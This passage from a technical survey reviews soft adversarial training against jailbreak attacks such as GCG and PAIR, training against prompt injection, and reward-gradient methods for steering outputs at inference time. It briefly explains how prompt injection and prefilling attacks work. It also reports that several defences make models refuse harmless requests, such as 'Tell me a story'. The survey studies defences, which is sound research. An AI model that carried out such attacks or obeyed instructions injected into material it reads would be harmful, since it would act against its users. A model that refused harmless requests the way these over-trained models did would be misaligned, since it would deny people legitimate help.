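| Llama2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 43.2 → 43.0 | 97.5% → 95% |

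CAT made GCG much less effective against every model, although CAT's training included no text attacks. CAT's protection against PAIR was uneven, with no improvement on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. CAPO did better on Phi-3-mini, reducing the success rate of both attacks to zero while the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests.

MMLU can miss excessive refusals because the standard test leaves out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template, Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions and Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused 308, while the undefended model refused none. The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse commands because of how they were phrased.

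### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden states instead of its input embeddings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the network into two parts. The first, f, turns the text into hidden states, and the second, g, turns those into predictions. The objective becomes

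$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

An earlier version by Casper and colleagues used perturbations optimised only to raise the ordinary training loss. The targeted version optimises them to elicit a particular harmful reply, as CAT does.

Hidden states already combine information from several words, so a small change to them may correspond to a different reading of the whole request. But they are further from what a user can control, and there may be no text that produces the perturbed state. Dékány and colleagues used latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama3-8B, which took 85 minutes on one H200 graphics card and cost only about $7.

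*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) links this approach to methods that adapt a model through small, low-rank changes to its hidden states. These methods could reduce the number of values to train.

### Adding real paraphrases

Dékány and colleagues argued that training only on soft-token perturbations leaves models open to many text attacks. Their method, MixAT, rewords half of the harmful requests and then perturbs the embeddings of all of them, reworded or not. The perturbations therefore start from more varied points.

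They tested each defence with direct requests and six kinds of attack, again on 40 harmful requests. The "At least one success" column gives the share of requests for which either the direct request or any of the attacks got a harmful reply. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that can look harmful. All results are for Llama3-8B.

| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | At least one success | MMLU | XSTest answered |
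|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 60.8 | 98.0% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% | 58.0 | 48.4% |
| LAT, released model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 58.3 | 63.6% |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 55.9 | 84.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70% | 60.2 | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 59.1 | 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 58.5 | 47.6% |

CAT protected the model from GCG but not from PAIR, while training on paraphrases did the reverse. MixAT, which combines the two, worked much better than either alone. Training with MixAT cost $8 to $22, depending on the hardware, and adding a small share of GCG examples raised the cost to $64. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded for 82.5% of requests after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT.

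MixAT's gain in robustness came with many more refusals. The model's MMLU score fell by less than two points, but it answered only 40% of the harmless XSTest requests. Some of its apparent robustness may come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request.

The retest also reversed one of the original comparisons. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with CAT and 60% against R2D2 (40% in their text). Dékány and colleagues attacked the released models and measured 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. PAIR's success rate depends on the attacking language model and on chance, so a low rate in one set of runs is weak evidence that a defence works.

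### Evidence that soft robustness carries over

In Gemma, CAPO's protection came from the soft attacks rather than from extra practice at refusing. The best evidence is that when Xhonneux and colleagues trained the model with CAPO's loss but no attacks, GCG's success fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for full CAPO.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under soft attacks and under GCG. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

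A theoretical argument comes from Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a simplified linear transformer that reads N worked examples in its prompt and predicts a number. After embedding-level adversarial training, its error when an attacker alters M of the examples by up to ρ is at most

$$\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1)$$

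where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training bound ε lowers this limit, so perturbing embeddings can protect against changes made before the embedding step.

However, the proof does not address the hardest part of the question, because its inputs are continuous vectors rather than tokens. Its formula for the trained model also suggests that robustness has a drawback. For a given embedding matrix, the prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows, so the model becomes more robust partly by responding less to every input.

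### Evidence that it does not carry over

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that training with soft perturbations protects a model against inputs close to each training request but misses other natural ways of asking for the same thing. They tested this with prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given reply. Their method, DAT, trains on prompts like these and perturbs their embeddings. The results below are for Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests.

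| Training | GCG success | Success of diffusion prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

CAT and LAT stopped most optimised attacks but hardly any of the natural-sounding prompts. The model trained without soft perturbations (fifth row) had the opposite weakness. It resisted most diffusion prompts, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time. CAT and DAT both reduced that attack's success rate to zero. Soft training thus seems to protect against small or random changes to a familiar request, but not against unfamiliar wording.

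DAT's advantage comes partly from having trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the test prompts, though for different requests. Training on 16 different prompts per harmful behaviour instead of one cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. DAT's MMLU score was within 0.1 points of the undefended model's.

Even the protection against GCG has been hard to reproduce. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained CAT from the public code and found no benefit on Llama2-7B. On Llama3-8B, GCG succeeded on four of 40 requests before training and nine after.

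| Model | Tested by | GCG success, undefended | GCG success after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Xhonneux and colleagues | 42.5% | 5% |
| Llama2-7B | Fu and Wang | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama2-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Dékány and colleagues | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Hu and colleagues | 39% | 4% |
| Llama3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 22.5% |

Some of the variation must come from the attack, since its success rate on the undefended Llama3-8B ranged from 10% to 47.5%. Training details also matter, because the released CAT version of Llama3-8B let through one of 40 requests, while the retrained version let through nine in the same tests.

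Xhonneux and colleagues found that a soft attack with no bound on its size broke every model they had trained, so someone who can feed vectors directly into an open model can still get past the defence.

### Usefulness after training

Soft adversarial training lowers exam scores only slightly, but it can sharply lower a model's win rate on ordinary requests. Fu and Wang measured this by having a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. CAT reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 91% to 16%, Vicuna-7B's from 77% to 37%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91% to 77%. Training took under 17 minutes per model.

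They tried to reduce the damage with a penalty that keeps the singular values of the embedding matrix close together, as their theory recommends. Vicuna's win rate rose to 65% with only slightly weaker protection from most attacks, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell further, from 46% to 30%. In the same comparison, they also reduced the weight on the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more helpful. Varying the penalty's strength had no consistent effect.

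Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, keeps the soft attacks but weights each example in proportion to exp(L/c), where L is the example's loss and c is adjusted during training. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at c = 1 and 55% at c = 10.

On Mistral-7B, this reduced GCG's success rate after CAT from 32.5% to 17.5%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. Other versions became far too cautious. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%. One version of Llama3-8B resisted every attack but refused 35% of harmless requests.

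### Prompt injection and a return to text

A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The model should ignore the instruction and carry on with the user's task. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried soft adversarial training against prompt injection by adding ten trainable vectors to each injected text. They tested three positions for the vectors, with five or ten gradient steps.

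None of the six set-ups beat training on fixed text examples. Injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time across the six, compared with 1.8% after training on the fixed examples. With the vectors at a sentence boundary, increasing the steps from five to ten lowered the injection success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the MMLU score dropped from 45.2% to 25.9%.

These rates come from fixed test attacks, which the baseline already stopped almost completely, so there was little room for improvement. Attacks that adapt to the model succeeded against the same baseline 85% to 95% of the time. The ten added vectors also differ from CAT's small changes to existing tokens, so the result doesn't rule out other forms of soft training.

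Chen and colleagues returned to searching for text, using a language model to propose injections and testing 240 for each training example. Running many searches in parallel cut the training time for Llama-3.1-8B to 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, but the total of 288 GPU-hours is still far more than CAT or MixAT needs. They also changed the training loss so that it no longer kept the model close to its undefended behaviour on injected text. Together, the new search and loss reduced the average success rate of three adaptive attacks from 89.6% to 10.5%, while average scores on six benchmarks of general ability stayed about the same.

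The search doesn't have to be repeated for every model. Chen and colleagues reused the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B in 7 hours on eight H200s. The adaptive attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% against the earlier defence, and benchmark performance again did not drop.

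## Refining responses with reward gradients, 2025–2026

Unlike adversarial training, which changes a model's weights before anyone uses it, inference-time alignment leaves the weights alone and uses extra computation on each response. Usually, the model generates several responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Since 2025, researchers have also used the reward gradient to change a response directly. Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA) and ∇-Reasoner both optimise the logits of a response, and they beat sampling in most of their developers' tests. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the gradient, because each method includes other steps that could help without it.

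### The best trade-off between reward and distance

A reward model is most reliable on text that resembles its training data, so raising its score without limit is risky. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the unmodified language model. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, state the standard objective, which is to find the distribution q over responses y to a prompt x that maximises

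$$J(q)=\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here r is the reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger α permits a larger departure from the reference model. The problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\alpha\, r(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives αr = log π* − log π_ref + log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

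$$J(q)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi^*\big)\Big)$$

Z(x) does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q equals π* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, and the good answer's reward is 2 points higher. At α = 1, the optimum gives the good answer 45% of the time. At α = 10, the value in SEA's main experiments, it gives the good answer practically every time, because each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000.

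Apart from the constant log Z(x), the negative logarithm of π* is

$$E(y)=-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\alpha\,r(x,y)$$

This is the kind of energy COLD and MuCoLa use, with −r as the constraint function and α as its weight. PPLM's target is the special case where the reward is an attribute's log-probability and α is 1. Methods built to control sentiment and keywords can therefore target the optimum of reward maximisation without training.

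### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, the main gradient-free rival, draws N responses independently from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. If a response has probability p, and all lower-scoring responses together have probability P, then *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives the chance that best-of-N returns it as

$$(P+p)^N-P^N$$

The chance of drawing the good answer in the example at least once is 57% with eight samples and 99.9% with 64. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra samples bring diminishing returns. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) adds that the result depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution, not its mean, so the method suits a model that is usually mediocre but occasionally excellent.

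The main argument for gradients in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is that best-of-N works badly when good answers are very rare. If the model gives a good answer once in a thousand attempts, 64 samples have only a 6% chance of including one, and reaching an even chance takes 693 samples.

Best-of-N is still a strong baseline. Earlier theoretical work judged it suboptimal on average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen N it is optimal for win rate, which is how often its response beats another in a direct comparison. Win rate may be the more relevant measure because reward models learn from such comparisons. Best-of-N also stays fairly close to the reference model, with a divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.17 for N = 64.

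### Simple Energy Adaptation

SEA takes a response from the language model, holds it as a sequence of logits ỹ and applies Langevin dynamics to the energy above. The correct update is

$$\tilde y\leftarrow\tilde y+\eta\,\nabla_{\tilde y}\Big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)+\alpha\,r(x,\tilde y)\Big)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;z$$

where z is standard normal noise. The published version has inconsistent signs. It defines E as log π_ref + αr, so that a higher E is better, but then subtracts the gradient of E. Taken literally, this would make the response both less fluent and less rewarded. The published plots show rewards rising during optimisation, so the code presumably moves in the right direction. The published algorithm also adds noise with a variance of 1 at every step, instead of the 0.2 that SEA's usual step size of 0.1 requires.

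In practice, SEA is more an optimiser than a sampler. It rescales the gradients with Adam and typically stops long before a Langevin chain would converge. Du and colleagues' objection to sampling text in a continuous space would apply even to an exact Langevin sampler. The main experiments run four chains for each prompt. SEA computes gradients with the straight-through estimator and uses a mask to restrict each position to the language model's top 10 tokens for safety and truthfulness, and its top 1,000 for mathematics.

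SEA then prompts the language model to rewrite the result, removing repetition and completing unfinished sentences. This deals with the fixed length of the optimised sequence, which had limited MuCoCO and COLD. The final wording therefore comes from ordinary generation, not from the optimised logits.

### Safer answers from weak models

AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues used a classifier to measure how often each method's responses were harmful. The "base" models had learned to follow instructions from examples but had no training on human preferences. Chunk-level beam search, in the fourth column, generates a few tokens at a time and keeps the continuations with the highest rewards.

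| Llama 3 model | Unmodified | Best-of-64 | Chunk-level beam search | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 65.96% | 43.85% | 24.81% | 5.58% |
| 3B base | 50.77% | 28.27% | 23.65% | 6.92% |
| 8B base | 14.42% | 8.85% | 6.35% | 3.85% |
| 1B Instruct | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.96% | 0.19% |

SEA did best with every model, and its advantage was largest with the weakest ones. The Instruct model already refused nearly everything, so the difference in the last row is only three requests. Beam search removed much of the harm that best-of-64 let through, so gradient-free search can do better than best-of-N.

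On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, SEA matched best-of-64 with the 1B base model (78% truthful) and beat it with the other three models. On 200 problems from the MATH dataset, the 1B Instruct model solved 32.0% with SEA, 16.0% with best-of-64 and 27.5% with neither.

The MATH baseline looks faulty, however. Best-of-8 averaged a reward of 4.84, while the single unmodified responses averaged 6.19. The best of eight responses can't have a lower expected reward than one response drawn the same way, so the two rows almost certainly used different sampling settings.

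SEA's text can be clumsy even after the rewrite. One answer states that CERN "achieved the major scientific event known the discovery of the Higgs boson particle".

### SEA without the reward

Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of SEA one at a time, using the 1B base model. Without SEA, 65.96% of the model's AdvBench responses were harmful and 59% of its TruthfulQA answers were truthful.

| Version | Harmful, four chains | Harmful, one chain | Truthful, four chains | Truthful, one chain |
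|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SEA | 5.58% | 13.65% | 78% | 69% |
| No reward term | 19.62% | 31.15% | 70% | 72% |
| No reference term | 12.69% | 25.38% | 71% | 76% |
| No noise | 6.73% | 17.31% | 75% | 71% |
| Random starting logits | 4.04% | 11.73% | 70% | 70% |

With four chains, full SEA reduced the harmful share by 60 percentage points. Without the reward term, the reduction was still 46 points, so the reward gradient accounts for only about 14. With one chain it accounts for about 17, which is also well under half of the total. For truthfulness, the gradient appeared to help with four chains, but with one chain the full method scored lowest of any version. These differences are only a few points and may be chance, since the test had only 100 questions.

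Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement seen without a reward to the random walk of Langevin dynamics, which they compare to drawing more samples. But noise made little difference in the full method. The rewrite is another possible cause, since a model asked to tidy a muddled draft may drop the harmful content. The table has no row for rewriting the original responses without optimisation, which would test this directly. If SEA also used the reward model to choose among its four chains, part of the benefit would come from ordinary best-of-N selection.

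Starting from random logits gave the lowest share of harmful responses. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original response is often harmful and therefore a poor starting point. In that case, the method is replacing the response more than refining it.

### ∇-Reasoner: the gradient proposes and the model rewrites

∇-Reasoner, which Wang and colleagues designed for mathematical reasoning, uses the same energy, with its own symbol λ in place of α. It uses the optimised logits much more sparingly than SEA does:

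1. The language model writes a complete answer, and ∇-Reasoner keeps the logits at every position.
2. Twenty gradient steps adjust all these logits to lower the energy, using the straight-through estimator and no noise.
3. ∇-Reasoner samples a new token from the optimised logits, but only for the first position.
4. If the token is the same as before, it stays. If it is different, the language model writes a new continuation from it, and the reward model scores both complete answers. The new token stays only if its answer scores higher.
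5. The chosen token joins the prompt, and the process repeats at the next position.

∇-Reasoner discards the optimised logits at later positions after they have influenced the first one through the gradient. The language model writes everything after a changed token, as in BOLT and DAB, so a bad gradient step can't leave a garbled sentence. The acceptance test gives further protection, within the limits of the reward model's accuracy.

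In one published example, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model first computes the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 = $120,000, which gives a loss of $10,000. At the position of the multiplication sign, the optimised logits are higher for a plus sign, so the text becomes "80,000 +" and the model continues from there. A second revision changes 120 to 200, which gives a new value of $200,000 and the correct profit of $70,000.

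Optimising at every token would be extremely slow, so Wang and colleagues added several shortcuts, the first of which is gradient caching. The straight-through estimator feeds real tokens to both models, so the gradient with respect to those tokens changes only when a different token has the highest logit at some position. Until then, ∇-Reasoner reuses the stored gradient and recomputes only the softmax part, which avoids 63.8% of the model calls needed to compute gradients.

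∇-Reasoner skips positions where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which removes 89.2% of the optimisation runs. It treats the model as confident when the entropy is below 0.25. With two plausible tokens, that means one has more than about 93% of the probability. If a token stays unchanged, ∇-Reasoner reuses the rest of the answer as the starting point for the next position. After eight complete or partial answers, it stops optimising and keeps the current text. If any one of these techniques is removed, a single problem often takes hours.

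### Small gains over sampling in mathematics

The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which the paper elsewhere identifies as the version specialised for mathematics. MATH-500, AMC and AIME are sets of competition problems. Self-consistency samples eight answers and returns the most common one, without a reward model. RAP is a tree search over reasoning steps.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME24 | AIME25 |
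|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 71.2% | 43.0% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| Self-consistency | 76.6% | 55.5% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Best-of-8 | 77.8% | 55.9% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| RAP | 80.2% | 54.6% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| ∇-Reasoner | 80.4% | 56.8% | 26.6% | 20.0% |

∇-Reasoner came first on three of the four tests, but by small margins. On MATH-500, it solved one more problem out of 500 than RAP and 13 more than best-of-8, in a single run. Self-consistency led on AIME25 by three answers out of 120, as Wang and colleagues ran its 30 problems four times. With the Qwen base model, that lead was larger, 20.0% to 15.0%.

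The improvement of over 20% claimed for ∇-Reasoner is relative to greedy decoding, and sampling achieves most of it. On MATH-500, the Qwen base model solved 43.8% of problems with greedy decoding, 70.2% with best-of-8 sampling and 71.0% with ∇-Reasoner.

The acceptance test provides better evidence that the gradient is informative. In best-of-N sampling, the k-th response is the best so far with probability 1/k. Among eight responses, the expected share that fail to improve on the earlier ones is therefore

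$$1-\frac{1}{8}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac18\Big)\approx 66.0\%$$

For the Instruct model, Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 66.5% without the optimisation and 28.9% with it. With ∇-Reasoner, the rate was 32.8% for the Qwen base model and 40.1% for Llama.

The two set-ups differ because ∇-Reasoner branches from a partly written answer instead of starting afresh. But if the new token came from the original distribution, the new answer would have no advantage over the old one and should fail at least about half the time. The failure rates of 29% to 40% are lower, which suggests that the gradient finds tokens that lead to higher rewards. The much smaller gains in accuracy suggest that many of these higher-scoring answers are no more correct.

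### A theorem about an idealised version

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem linking gradient steps on a response to reinforcement learning, which trains the model's weights to earn higher rewards. Both can lead to the same optimum, π*. The proof treats a response as a continuous vector v that follows the noisy gradient flow

$$dv=-\nabla\mathcal L(v)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB,\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}-\lambda r$$

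where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of many small random steps. If a large collection of such vectors has density ρ, the density changes according to

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla\mathcal L+\nabla\rho\big)$$

The first term describes movement along the gradient and the second the spreading caused by noise. They cancel when ρ is proportional to exp(−𝓛), which equals π_ref exp(λr). (The published proof has several reversed signs, but the conclusion is right.)

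This density also follows a Wasserstein gradient flow of the reinforcement-learning objective. Such a flow is steepest descent for a whole distribution, where the size of a change depends on how far probability has to move. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) cites the same connection between Langevin dynamics and Wasserstein flows as existing work. The theorem mainly adds an interpretation. Reinforcement learning performs the optimisation once, by changing the weights, while test-time optimisation repeats it for every answer.

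∇-Reasoner does not meet the theorem's conditions because its flow lacks the noise that keeps samples spread out. Suppose v is a single number, π_ref is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λr(v) = v. The target π* is then a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Without noise, every starting point moves towards 1, so the distribution eventually shrinks to a single value.

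∇-Reasoner also stops early, after twenty steps. In this example, twenty plain gradient steps of size 0.01 would move the mean only to 0.18 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.82. ∇-Reasoner uses the AdamW optimiser, so its steps have different sizes.

The theorem also assumes that the language model assigns a density to continuous vectors, whereas a real model assigns probabilities to tokens. ∇-Reasoner's straight-through gradient is not the exact gradient of 𝓛, and its acceptance test compares only the answers' rewards, not their probabilities under the reference model. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect gradient steps to help, but no guarantee about the answers ∇-Reasoner returns.

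### Fewer model calls but far more arithmetic

Wang and colleagues measure computation in model calls. Generating one token counts as one call. A pass over a complete answer also counts as one call, because a graphics processor can handle all positions of an existing text in parallel. By this count, ∇-Reasoner makes up to 40.2% fewer calls than its sampling baselines.

The measure favours methods that process whole texts, because it ignores how much arithmetic each call involves. In a test on 83 AMC problems, ∇-Reasoner used 2.46 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about 26 times as many as the 9.54 × 10¹⁵ used by best-of-8. With as many operations as ∇-Reasoner, best-of-N could draw roughly 200 answers instead of eight.

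Elapsed time was much closer, at 152.1 seconds for ∇-Reasoner and 136.1 for best-of-8. Generating tokens one by one leaves much of a processor's capacity unused, while optimisation uses it well. However, Wang and colleagues obtained these times by replaying recorded runs under ideal conditions, with all problems run in parallel on eight H200 processors. Even then, ∇-Reasoner was 12% slower, despite making fewer calls.

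SEA compares better with sampling because the baseline it is tested against draws more responses. With an 8B model, best-of-64 took 7.3 seconds per response and left 8.85% of AdvBench responses harmful. SEA with four chains and ten steps took 5.8 seconds and left 4.04% harmful. SEA needed 1.7 times as much memory per processor because it stores intermediate values for backpropagation.

### An independent test of SEA

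In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested SEA on Instruct models while developing a competing method, GGRO. They tested safety with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score helpfulness. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

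| Model and method | Attack success | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unmodified | 54.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 8B, best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 8B, SEA | 42.2% | 7.34 | 87.8% | 49.9% |
| Llama 8B, GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3B, unmodified | 67.8% | 7.66 | 80.0% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3B, best-of-64 | 65.9% | 8.11 | 86.0% | 44.2% |
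| Llama 3B, SEA | 64.1% | 6.89 | 76.0% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3B, GGRO | 59.4% | 8.11 | 86.0% | 44.6% |

SEA made both models less helpful, and it made the 3B model worse at reasoning. It did worse than best-of-64 in every comparison except safety with the 3B model. Lin and Zhang attribute this to incoherent text, which the rewriting step can't fully repair because it is limited by the language model's ability.

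The safety results also differ from the original ones. In a test of 50 requests, Yuan and colleagues had found that no prefilling attack succeeded against a 1B Instruct model with SEA. They argued that SEA recovers from a harmful opening because it revises all positions at once. In Lin and Zhang's test, most attacks on the 3B model still succeeded.

Lin and Zhang had reason to favour their own method, though they report tuning every baseline. Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement. SEA's largest gains came with weak base models, whose responses left a lot of room for improvement. An Instruct model's answer is usually good already, so changing many of its tokens at once is more likely to damage it. Nobody seems to have published a similar independent test of ∇-Reasoner.

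### Gradients that suggest one token at a time

Like ∇-Reasoner, GGRO uses the gradient to suggest a token and lets the language model continue from it. It writes greedily until the model becomes uncertain about the next token. The reward gradient then suggests a different first token for the segment just written, and the model writes the segment again. After up to eight versions, GGRO keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on. (The printed formula favours tokens that lower the reward, another apparent sign error. The method's candidates score higher than ordinary samples, so the code probably has the correct sign.)

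Lin and Zhang removed only the gradient from GGRO, which turns it into best-of-N sampling on segments. Safety clearly worsened, with the attack success rate rising from 26.0% to 38.0%, but reasoning accuracy hardly changed, falling by two questions out of 100 on ARC-Challenge and about two out of 210 on MMLU-Pro.

PPLM showed a similar pattern in 2019, when using the gradient worked better than ranking samples mainly for text that GPT-2 rarely wrote unaided. Refusals are probably also rare after a compliant opening, so sampling finds few of them. But a model that can solve a problem will often do so within a few attempts, so the gradient adds less.

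GGRO was also faster than best-of-64 on long answers. For 100 MMLU-Pro questions, it took 367 minutes, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64. On short helpfulness answers it was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

### Random directions and rewards without gradients

*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the direction of the update matters. The method inserts a few adjustable vectors between the prompt and the answer at an intermediate layer. It updates them with the score-function estimator, so it needs no gradient through a reward model.

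Yu and colleagues then replaced the estimated gradients with random directions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning averaged 55.9% across three models and three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 60.6% for random directions and 64.0% for reward-derived directions. More than half of the improvement came from inserting the vectors and moving them at random, and the reward added the rest. Their method edits hidden states, not soft tokens, but the result supports a similar reading of SEA, in which disturbing the model's first answer helps even without guidance.

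Estimating the gradient from rewards also removes the need to backpropagate through the reward model, which SEA and ∇-Reasoner must do. ∇-Reasoner also requires the reward model to share the language model's vocabulary, so Wang and colleagues paired Qwen models with a Qwen-based reward model and Llama with a Llama-based one. In their tests, moving from a 4B to an 8B Qwen reward model raised MATH-500 accuracy by only 0.4 points. But these requirements rule out reward models from other families and exact checks such as running a program against its tests, all of which best-of-N can use.

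MISVO, the method of Entesari and colleagues, has the same freedom. It adds a steering vector u to the hidden state just before the output layer at each position, samples several responses and moves the vectors towards the tokens of those that score above average. To limit the departure from the reference model, it penalises an approximation to the KL divergence, which for small vectors is half the variance of the resulting changes in the logits:

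$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{j\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(Uu)_j\big]$$

U is the unembedding matrix. Raising every logit by the same amount costs nothing, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

MISVO and best-of-N generated and scored the same number of responses in the comparison, although MISVO needs extra computation for its updates. MISVO achieved a higher average best reward in six of the seven combinations of model and task, which covered human preferences and programming. Its responses were about as varied and coherent as those from best-of-N.

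## Reward guidance in diffusion language models, 2022–2026

SEA and ∇-Reasoner revise whole answers from models that write one token at a time. A diffusion language model revises the whole text as it generates it, starting from noise or blanks and refining every position over many steps. A reward gradient can influence each step.

### Two kinds of diffusion

Continuous diffusion works on embeddings. Let x₀ be the embeddings of a real text. Training mixes them with Gaussian noise ε,

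$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises. A network learns to predict x₀ from x_t. To write a text, the model starts from pure noise, predicts x₀, mixes in slightly less noise than before and repeats. At the end it turns each vector into a word.

Masked diffusion, the main discrete version, masks some of the tokens during training instead of adding noise, and the network learns to fill them in. Generation starts with every position masked. At each step the network gives a probability distribution for every masked position, and the sampler fills in a few of them, often those with the most confident predictions. In the usual version, a token stays fixed once the sampler has chosen it.

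Dieleman (2026) writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that discrete methods had largely replaced continuous ones for language, but that continuous diffusion is now making a comeback. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a discrete model that refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on one H100 processor. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presents Sigma, a continuous model whose versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters are competitive with discrete models in mathematics and coding. Mardani argues for continuous diffusion partly on the grounds that discrete models are harder to steer.

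Gradient guidance suits both kinds of diffusion model better than it suits left-to-right generation. A left-to-right model has no estimate of the words still to come, so PPLM had to score unfinished text. A diffusion model predicts the complete text at every step, and a score for that prediction has a gradient at every position not yet fixed. Later steps can also correct some of the errors caused by a bad update.

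Gradient guidance suits continuous diffusion best, because the gradient can move the vectors themselves and the network has learned to handle noisy vectors. In masked diffusion, the gradient can change only the distributions for positions still masked, so it can't correct a token the sampler has already filled in.

### Diffusion-LM

*Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* introduced gradient control of this kind in 2022. Diffusion-LM has 80 million parameters and generates up to 64 tokens. It learns its own word embeddings, with only 16 numbers per word for restaurant reviews and 128 for short stories.

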